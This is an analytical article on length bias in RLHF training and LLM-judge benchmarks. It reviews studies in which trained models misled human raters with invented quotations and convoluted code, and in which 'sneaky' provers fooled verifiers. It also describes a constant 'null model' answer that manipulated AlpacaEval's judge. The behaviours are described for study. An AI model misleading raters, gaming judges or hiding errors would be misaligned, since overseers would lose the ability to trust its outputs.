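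Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens while the other has 2,000. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token a penalty of 0.005 in the shorter answer and 0.0005 in the longer one. The formula therefore favors longer wrong answers, because training discourages each of their tokens much less. Correct answers get more encouragement per token if they are short, so the same division favors brevity when the model is right.

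Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on math problems. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so no judge could have favored length. With standard GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward began improving more slowly.

The researchers then trained the model with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which doesn't divide by the number of tokens or the standard deviation. This limited the growth in answer length. On five math benchmarks, the model's wrong answers were substantially shorter, while its reasoning performance stayed about the same. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the experiment doesn't show how much of the growth came from dividing by length. Answers still became longer with Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so some of the extra length may have been useful reasoning.

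Other studies support parts of this account. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than one trained only on correct answers, as the formula predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Qwen model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. The second finding is weaker evidence because hard problems may cause both long answers and errors.

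The size of the effect depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is usually modest in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each update. In GSPO, a related algorithm, correct answers tend to dominate the updates, and the same division can make answers shorter. By November 2026, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) listed Dr. GRPO among the named fixes for problems with GRPO.

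The problem also affects PPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's own formula does not. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used two years earlier, so some of the growth in answer length that Singhal's group observed may have come from the code. But their harmlessness training did not lengthen answers, and balancing the Stack Exchange data shortened them, so the reward models were probably the main cause.

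Li and colleagues' GRPO formula does not divide by answer length. If their code matches the formula, dividing by length can't explain why their models' answers doubled in length.

Their formula divides each score's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify a reward model's length bias. Suppose a group contains only the two answers about Schrödinger's cat, with scores of 4.48 and 4.66. The average is 4.57 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the advantages are −1 and +1. They would also be −1 and +1 if the scores were 0 and 10. When a group's answers are about equally good and differ mainly in length, a reward model's slight preference for the longer ones can therefore influence training as much as a large difference in quality would.

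If a reward model favors long answers, dividing by length may partly offset that preference. Long answers will tend to score above the group average, and the division weakens the reinforcement each of their tokens receives.

### Excess length in recent models

Training experiments show what can lengthen answers, but they don't measure how wordy finished chatbots are. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures this for 76 models with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a short answer should be enough. Sixty of the prompts are empty or ambiguous messages such as "42", 126 are factual questions, and 118 ask for a single line of code.

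For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. They then counted how many more characters each model used, leaving out hidden reasoning and Markdown symbols. When they asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the name. Gemini 3 Pro added Jupiter's diameter, its mass compared with the other planets and the number of Earths that would fit inside it.

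The table shows the median number of extra characters for each kind of prompt. The overall figure is the average of the three medians.

| Model | Overall | Ambiguous messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 126.3 | 129 | 248 | 2 |
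| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, wrote the least unnecessary text of all 76 models. GLM-4.5 wrote the most, with an overall figure of 1,427 characters, about 63 times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The amount also varied by task. GPT-5 added almost nothing to factual answers but a great deal to its replies to ambiguous messages, while Grok 4 added 248 characters to a typical factual answer and 2 to a line of code.

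The results don't clearly show that models are becoming wordier. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones had slightly more excess length. The correlation was 0.21, which could easily be due to chance, and release date would account for only about 4% of the variation. Models from the same developer can differ much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly three times as much excess text as Claude Opus 4.5, so developers can evidently build capable models that keep simple answers fairly short.

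YapBench also can't show why a model is wordy. Borisov and colleagues point to judges that reward length as a likely cause, but they did not examine how the models were trained. Some developers may want their chatbots to volunteer more information.

Some of the extra text is also useful. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat or sand, makes a place a desert. YapBench counts that explanation as excess, but many readers would expect the answer to be the Sahara and might well want the explanation. The newest models in the study date from December 2025, so the results may not hold for models released since.

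## Whether training teaches wordiness that hides mistakes

None of the main experiments directly shows that training teaches models to hide mistakes in long answers. Some show that training can make answers longer, and others show that it can make wrong answers more convincing. In the best-known study of the second effect, raters accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the same models before training, but the models misled them more through invented evidence and hard-to-read code than through length. Other researchers have also challenged how that study trained its models.

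### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that training rewards this kind of wordiness runs as follows:

1. Judges reward length.
2. Longer answers contain more errors that judges don't catch.
3. Training makes a policy produce more of whatever judges reward.
4. Training therefore favors answers whose length conceals their mistakes.

There is direct evidence that many judges reward length and that training amplifies small preferences. Longer factual answers also seem to contain more errors, but the evidence that readers catch a smaller share of those errors is weak. The conclusion that training teaches wordiness that hides mistakes is an inference from these points.

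Combining two earlier worked examples shows what the inference depends on. Suppose a policy at first writes the 5-claim and 20-claim answers equally often, and training on a 55.7% preference for longer answers raises the share of 20-claim answers to 91%. The hurried reader checks three claims in any answer, and the patient reader checks 60% of the claims in any answer.

| Average per answer | Before training | After training |
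|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Caught by the hurried reader | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Missed by the hurried reader | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Caught by the patient reader | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Missed by the patient reader | 0.25 | 0.37 |

After training, the hurried reader misses nearly two thirds more errors but catches the same number as before. The patient reader also misses more errors, but catches more too, which is some reason to start rating long answers lower. The argument that training teaches wordiness that hides mistakes therefore holds only if most raters resemble the hurried reader.

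A related argument applies regardless of length. A mistake lowers an answer's reward only if the rater catches it. A policy can therefore earn the same increase in reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are harder to notice.

### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training has this effect on real raters. They used two tasks where they could check whether answers were correct.

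In the first task, the questions were about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers hired 45 people from the freelance site Upwork and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, especially any who agreed with the model blindly. Most of the 35 who remained described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

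In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote. Each problem had 34 official tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, using PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

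| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the raters' error rate by 14.4. Raters make an error when they approve a wrong program or reject a correct one. If correctness stayed the same, the two figures could rise by almost the same amount only if practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

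Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after training, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters can't explain it either. The raters also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is the least certain statistically, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

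The researchers also trained models with rewards only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused most of the effect.

### Invented evidence and unreadable code

To find out why raters accepted more wrong answers, Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after training and read the raters' explanations.

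On the questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected toward open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer in general terms. After training, it defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including one about a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. The rater agreed with the model and mentioned the statistics.

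The trained model also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its arguments were more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its mistakes about cause and effect were also subtler.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests. In one case, the model's program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test a rater wrote. Its program from after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater tried. The model had presumably become good at simple tests because training rewarded it for passing them. The reward did not measure readability, so the tangled code was a by-product.

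Length is not among these tactics. Invented quotations add length, so some of the trained model's arguments may well have been longer, but the study did not vary length or test its effect. The programs could not exceed 384 tokens during training, which left little room to hide a bug in extra code.

Wen and colleagues also treat length as a separate problem. They list the long answers that Singhal and colleagues' training produced as an unintended result that does not mislead people. That classification is untested, because Singhal and colleagues measured growth in length but had no human judges. Wen and colleagues did measure whether people were misled in their own study, but they did not isolate the effect of length.

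### The 2026 re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), had planned to build on this study. When they ran its code on the questions, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Before training, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They traced the problem to missing information. During training, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. According to GPT-4o, 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training data lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The policy therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound right.

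The programming task had a milder version of the same issue. The code cut off the descriptions of about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this, together with the 384-token limit on programs, may have encouraged dense or complicated ones.

They then reran one of the three settings, the questions with the reward model built from Arena votes. With the original setup, they got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. For the corrected version, they made three changes:

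- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts.
- They had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. In the original study, it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%.

Another run kept the new model and instructions but again left out the text that had originally been missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original fall in accuracy entirely to the missing text, but accuracy did not fall in this run either. The new model or the new instructions must also have mattered, and the researchers did not test those separately.

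Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the part of the study with human raters, so the rerun provides no direct evidence about them. They did not rerun the other question setting or the programming task either, and they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result.

They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. But they object that the study shows little about how often it happens in standard training on annotators' judgments, and that it probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

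Wen and colleagues responded in a reply published with the critique. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision, and withheld the article from the reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts as the leading labs can. They did not prompt, train or reward the models to deceive people, and they stand by the word "unintended", though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

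Chandna and colleagues object that the paper by Wen and colleagues never mentions these choices. They add that judges in the earlier debate research it cites as a precedent had help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the story. An appendix table in the original paper does leave the passage out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so readers could hardly have learned the design from the table.

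The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Many raters can't check every claim in a long answer, so a reward model that can't check any is an extreme but reasonable substitute for them. A policy that can't see most of the text it has to answer questions about is much less typical, and it has little chance to earn reward by being right. The question-answering results are therefore good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can rarely find the right ones, but much weaker evidence about models that could have learned to answer correctly. The programming results have held up better so far, mainly because nobody in this exchange has rerun those experiments.

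### Longer answers from uncertain models

A model may also write more when it is unsure. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) calls this verbosity compensation and compares it to human hesitation. The paper defines it as giving a response that could be shorter without losing information, despite being told to be concise.

They tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose on 29.4% of questions on average, and on 50.4% of those about books and film scripts. One model, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, wrote "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Another, asked for the size of a dataset, wrote that it was very large.

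Verbose responses were usually worse. The researchers measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. Adding words to a response can raise its recall but never lower it. Even so, concise responses scored 12.1 points higher on average across all the models and datasets. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers. Uncertainty also rose with response length in the four models where the researchers measured it.

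If the same pattern held for full-length answers, a judge who favors length would tend to choose answers that the model was less sure of, even if their length hid nothing. But Zhang, Das and Zhang compared responses to different questions, while a preference pair contains two answers to the same question. A model may write more on hard questions even if its longer answer to a given question is no worse than its shorter one. A four-word response is also very different from a padded essay, and the study did not test whether training on preferences causes the behavior.

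### Training answers to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closer to showing that training can make answers both longer and harder to check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the model still got the right answers.

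The researchers gave raters 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), raters made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

The study shows that training can make mistakes harder to find even without any reward for convincing people. It isn't an example of the four-step argument, because no judge rewarded length. The solutions were also strange, not just long, and the study does not separate the effects of the two.

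To keep solutions easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The goal has two parts:

- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it.

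Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then writes solutions in one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky", and its reward depends on how far the verifier's score for each solution exceeds the average for that problem. In the helpful role, a solution that scores 0.5 above average earns +0.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the rewards are reversed. Any solution that does not beat the average gets −1. The next verifier trains partly on the latest sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked in one round tend to fail in the next.

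After several rounds of training, raters could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training. But the method improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that models solved about 60% of problems with the method and about 80% when trained only for correct answers.

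The sneaky solutions show how errors can become harder to find without extra words. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A later, shorter one does all its arithmetic correctly but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so the father's age comes out as 75 instead of 45. Raters also became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

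Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, much as ordinary RLHF rewards a policy using a reward model. Against weaker verifiers, the prover eventually learned to score well while getting more than 80% of the training problems wrong. Retraining the verifier on those failures generally delayed this, but the researchers did not find that it made solutions easier for people to judge.

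The loss of accuracy in the prover–verifier game may be avoidable. Kim and Lee first trained one model to solve math problems, then trained a second to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The second model had to keep the first one's answer, even when it was wrong. The first model solved 57.0% of test problems, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were right, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game.

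The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training. So rewarding a model for being easy to check may reduce wordiness without an explicit penalty for length. But Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, and both studies used simple math problems with known answers. Developers usually have no such answers for the advice and explanations they ask people to judge.

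### Side effect or aim

Training can produce misleading answers even if the model doesn't aim to mislead. In the worked example at the start of this section, the policy doesn't need to know which claims are wrong. Raters miss more errors only because it writes long answers more often.

The dispute over Wen and colleagues' study is about the developers' intentions rather than the models'. Wen and colleagues call the behavior unintended, meaning that the developers did not set out to produce it. Chandna and colleagues reply that the training setup pushed the models toward it. Neither side showed that a model had recognized an answer as wrong and written its argument to keep raters from noticing.

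The missing text makes it less likely that the policy was hiding known mistakes in the question-answering task. If it usually couldn't identify the right answer, its invented quotations were more like support for a guess than an attempt to hide a known mistake.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own trained model. That result would be expected if the misleading answers were a side effect of training, but the probe may just have been unsuited to detecting them.

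The sneaky prover had something like an aim to conceal errors, because Kirchner and colleagues told the model to be sneaky and rewarded wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

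## How AlpacaEval removes length from its win rate

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for a judge's preference for long answers by adjusting the score, without changing the judge. It estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the answers they compete with. A model therefore gains much less from simply writing more. But the correction can also remove credit for useful detail, and it doesn't catch errors that the judge missed.

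### The benchmark and its question

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are meant to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the standard version, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and judges the tested model's answers against them. For each instruction, the judge sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

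AlpacaEval's designers at first made no adjustment for length, because people preferred longer answers about as often as the GPT-4 judge did. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time and an early GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could gain much more from length than human raters would probably have given them.

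*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Its method keeps the original comparisons, unlike AdapAlpaca, and uses a regression to predict what the judge would have preferred in that case.

### The regression

The regression predicts the log odds that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to a given instruction:

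log odds = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first part is the model term. θₘ is the general strength of the tested model, and θ_b is that of the baseline.

The second part is the length term. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. φ measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on length for this pair of models.

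The last part, the instruction term, accounts for models having different strengths. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. Here γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values measure how much that difficulty matters for each model.

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It gives 0.46 if the model's answer is half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.76 for one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. The first few hundred extra characters can therefore matter a lot, while lengthening an already long answer changes almost nothing. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected strongly diminishing returns from length.

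Length-Controlled AlpacaEval first estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. It then keeps those values fixed and fits the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. The estimate of the length coefficient, φ, depends on differences among a single model's answers. This coefficient is positive if the judge favors a model's answers more on instructions where they are longer than the baseline's, and difficulty doesn't explain the pattern.

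To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, turn the remaining log odds into a probability for each instruction, and average the results:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(model term + instruction term)))

The length-corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and if model A scores 60% against model B, B scores 40% against A. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, would lose these properties.

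### A worked example

Suppose the model and instruction terms for one instruction add up to −0.4, so the judge would slightly favor the baseline at equal length. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.91. The length term is then 0.91 × 0.76, or about +0.69.

The total is +0.29, which gives the model a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. The length term of 0.69 doubles the odds of winning, which is enough here to make the weaker answer more likely to win.

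The table shows the same calculation for answers of other lengths.

| Length of the model's answer | Length term | Raw chance of winning | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.69 | 25% | 40% |
| Same as the baseline's | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| One standard deviation longer | +0.69 | 57% | 40% |
| Two standard deviations longer | +0.88 | 62% | 40% |

So the correction also raises the scores of models that write less than the baseline. In this example, the short answer gains 15 points.

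### Tests with concise and verbose prompts

Dubois and colleagues tested whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They ran several models with the standard prompt, with one that asked for as much detail as possible, and with one that asked for concise answers that kept all the necessary information. The table gives win rates in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Corrected: standard | Corrected: concise | Corrected: verbose |
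|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The correction shrank the baseline model's win-rate gap between the concise and verbose prompts from 41 points to 10, and almost eliminated Mixtral's. But Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from the verbose prompt, compared with 15 before. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, though its scores roughly doubled, so the gap was smaller in proportion. The correction therefore makes the benchmark harder to game with a prompt, but a developer could still gain several points this way with some models.

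Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models that appeared on both. Removing length from the win rate raised the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, from 0.94 to 0.98, so the typical difference between a model's two ranks fell from about four places to about two. The improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

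The models that rose most in the rankings after the length correction tended to be proprietary ones with short answers. GPT-4 from June 2023, which averaged 1,140 characters, climbed 20 places. Snorkel's version of Mistral, which was trained on preferences and averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places. The models that fell most were open ones trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's preference for length.

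The researchers also tried two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate when its answer is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Variation across the three prompts | Correlation with Arena | Points gained by cutting answers short |
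|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 26% | 0.94 | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-normalized score did surprisingly well for such a simple method, and it was harder to game by cutting answers short.

### The guard against truncated answers

The last column of the table refers to a trick that the correction makes possible. A developer could keep the model's best answers at full length and cut all the others to a few characters. The model would lose almost every comparison where its answer was cut, but the regression could attribute those losses to length.

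Suppose someone cuts all but 80 of a model's 805 answers very short. The full-length answers win 60% of their comparisons and the short ones lose all of theirs, so the raw win rate is about 6%. A regression without any safeguard could attribute the losses to length and predict a win rate close to 60% at equal length.

Dubois and colleagues limit this with regularization, a penalty that discourages large values of φ when they fit the regression. The regression then attributes poor results first to the model's general strength, and only the remainder to length. When they tried the trick on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected win rate was 25.9% without regularization. With regularization, the corrected rate fell to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate. Regularization had no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

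### When length carries information

A more basic problem is that the regression has no term for how much useful information an answer contains. If a model's longer answers win because they explain more, φ includes the value of the explanation, and setting the length term to zero removes that value from the win rate.

In the worked example, length added 0.69 to the log odds. If all of that came from padding, the corrected figure of 40% is fair. If all of it came from useful detail, the judge's original figure of 57% is fair. If half came from each, the fair figure is about 49%. All three cases produce the same verdicts and the same lengths, so the regression can't distinguish them.

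Asking GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, for more detail raised its raw win rate from 50% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate only to 51.6%. The correction attributes nearly all of the gain to length. Yet the 25 people in Hu and colleagues' study also preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. If they valued the information and not just the length, the correction removes most of a lead that the detailed answers deserved.

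Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. That assumption is reasonable for a leaderboard that developers are trying to climb, but less so for a user who wants a thorough answer and would happily read twice as much.

The corrected score is also a prediction about answers that the model never wrote. GPT-4 from June 2023 had a corrected win rate of 30.2% with the standard prompt, when its answers were much shorter than the baseline's. When asked for more detail, it had a raw win rate of only 23.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a corrected rate of 19.3% with the standard prompt and a raw rate of 12.8% when asked for more detail. Both models' verbose answers may still have been shorter than the baseline's, so these gaps don't prove the predictions wrong. But a model that writes good short answers may not be able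 to write equally good long ones.

The prediction is least reliable for models whose answers are nearly always longer or nearly always shorter than the baseline's. Few comparisons are then at similar lengths, so the regression's estimate depends heavily on the assumed tanh curve.

The correction is also limited because each model has a single φ for all 805 instructions, while extra length may be welcome in a travel plan and annoying in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Fein and colleagues point out that because the adjustment is learned across all examples, it may not hold for new prompts or for choosing among several answers to the same prompt. The corrected win rate is better suited to comparing models than to deciding which of two answers is too long.

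### Agreement with Arena voters

The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena is the main evidence that the correction brings scores closer to human judgment. But Arena's voters may favor long answers too. Arena's ranking changed when LMSYS adjusted it for length and Markdown (*Does style matter?*, 2024). Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and note that its users may pay more attention to surface features than to factual accuracy.

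Removing length from AlpacaEval made its ranking agree more with Arena's, which suggests that GPT-4's verdicts depended on length more than those of Arena voters did. The correction therefore probably removed some excess length bias. But the closer agreement doesn't show that it removed the right amount, because Arena voters may favor length too. If they do, a score that kept exactly as much length bias as theirs might match Arena's ranking even better and still be biased.

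The human labels collected during AlpacaEval's development also favor longer answers. The project collected four crowd workers' choices for each of about 650 instructions and measured how well various judges predicted the majority's choice. A GPT-4 judge was right 69.2% of the time and a single crowd worker 65.7% of the time. Always picking the longer answer, which doesn't require reading either one, was right 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points below the crowd worker. The project's maintainers also noticed that their crowd workers tended to favor length and lists over factual accuracy.

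A high correlation across 38 models can also be weak evidence that a benchmark ranks closely matched models correctly. The models ranged from weak to strong, and most benchmarks can separate weak models from strong ones. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena, argued that Spearman correlation ignores the uncertainty in each rank and doesn't penalize mistakes among the top models enough. When LMSYS accounted for that uncertainty, the agreement between MT-Bench and Arena fell from 91.3% to 22.6%. LMSYS was introducing a competing benchmark, Arena-Hard, at the time, but its objection applies to any ranking with many near-ties.

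### A high score for a constant answer

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a model can get a high corrected win rate without answering the question. They submitted a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction. The text contained no useful information, so a human judge would presumably never have chosen it.

Texts that only asked the judge for a good rating, or described the answer as accurate and complete, won less than 1% of the time. The researchers then designed a text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. They didn't use AlpacaEval's 805 instructions to design it, so a cheater would not need to know the questions in advance.

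| Submission | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified model at the time | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Constant answer, first version | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Constant answer, optimized version | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The constant answer beat the best verified model by 29 points on the corrected score. The correction raised the constant answer's win rate, by 17 points for the first version and almost 10 for the optimized version. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase to the answer's short length. The baseline's answers were usually longer, so the regression predicted that the constant answer would do even better at equal length.

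The main weakness here is the judge, since the same approach also earned 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, without length correction. No ordinary model would produce such a text by accident, so the corrected scores of honest submissions may still be useful. But the correction depends entirely on the judge's verdicts, and if the judge prefers a useless answer, the regression treats that preference as a sign of quality.

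Developers can also aim for a high corrected score by legitimate means. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) combined several variants of DPO and raised the corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 22.9% to 51.7%, slightly ahead of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers used AlpacaEval to decide which variants and settings to keep, so some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark and its judge. Few people would conclude from this score that the small model is better than GPT-4 Turbo in general.

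### Errors at equal length

Comparing answers at equal length does not help a judge notice mistakes. The regression uses the judge's verdicts, the lengths of the answers, and the identities of the models and instructions, none of which shows whether a claim is true.

The two answers about Schrödinger's cat illustrate this. Without its closing remark, the wrong answer was almost the same length as the correct one, but the reward model still scored it only 0.01 lower. So removing the advantage of length would stop the wrong answer from winning because of its padding, but the error would still barely lower its score.

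The same applies to whole models. Suppose two models write answers of the same length, but one makes twice as many factual errors, and the judge misses them all. The length term is zero for both models, and they get the same corrected score. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that automatic judges tend to weigh an answer's style more than its content, including its factual accuracy. It advises against using the benchmark for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

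If errors are harder to notice in long answers, the length correction removes part of the reward for length. That may reduce the incentive to pad, but errors the judge misses still count as correct.

### Use in 2026

According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide from the AI software company Klu, AlpacaEval's public leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The null model is still at the top, with 86.46%. In August 2025, the software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

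Researchers still use the corrected win rate to compare training methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports it next to the raw win rate. Fein and colleagues used it to compare two ways of removing length bias from reward models, and also tested both on math problems, where they could measure correctness directly.

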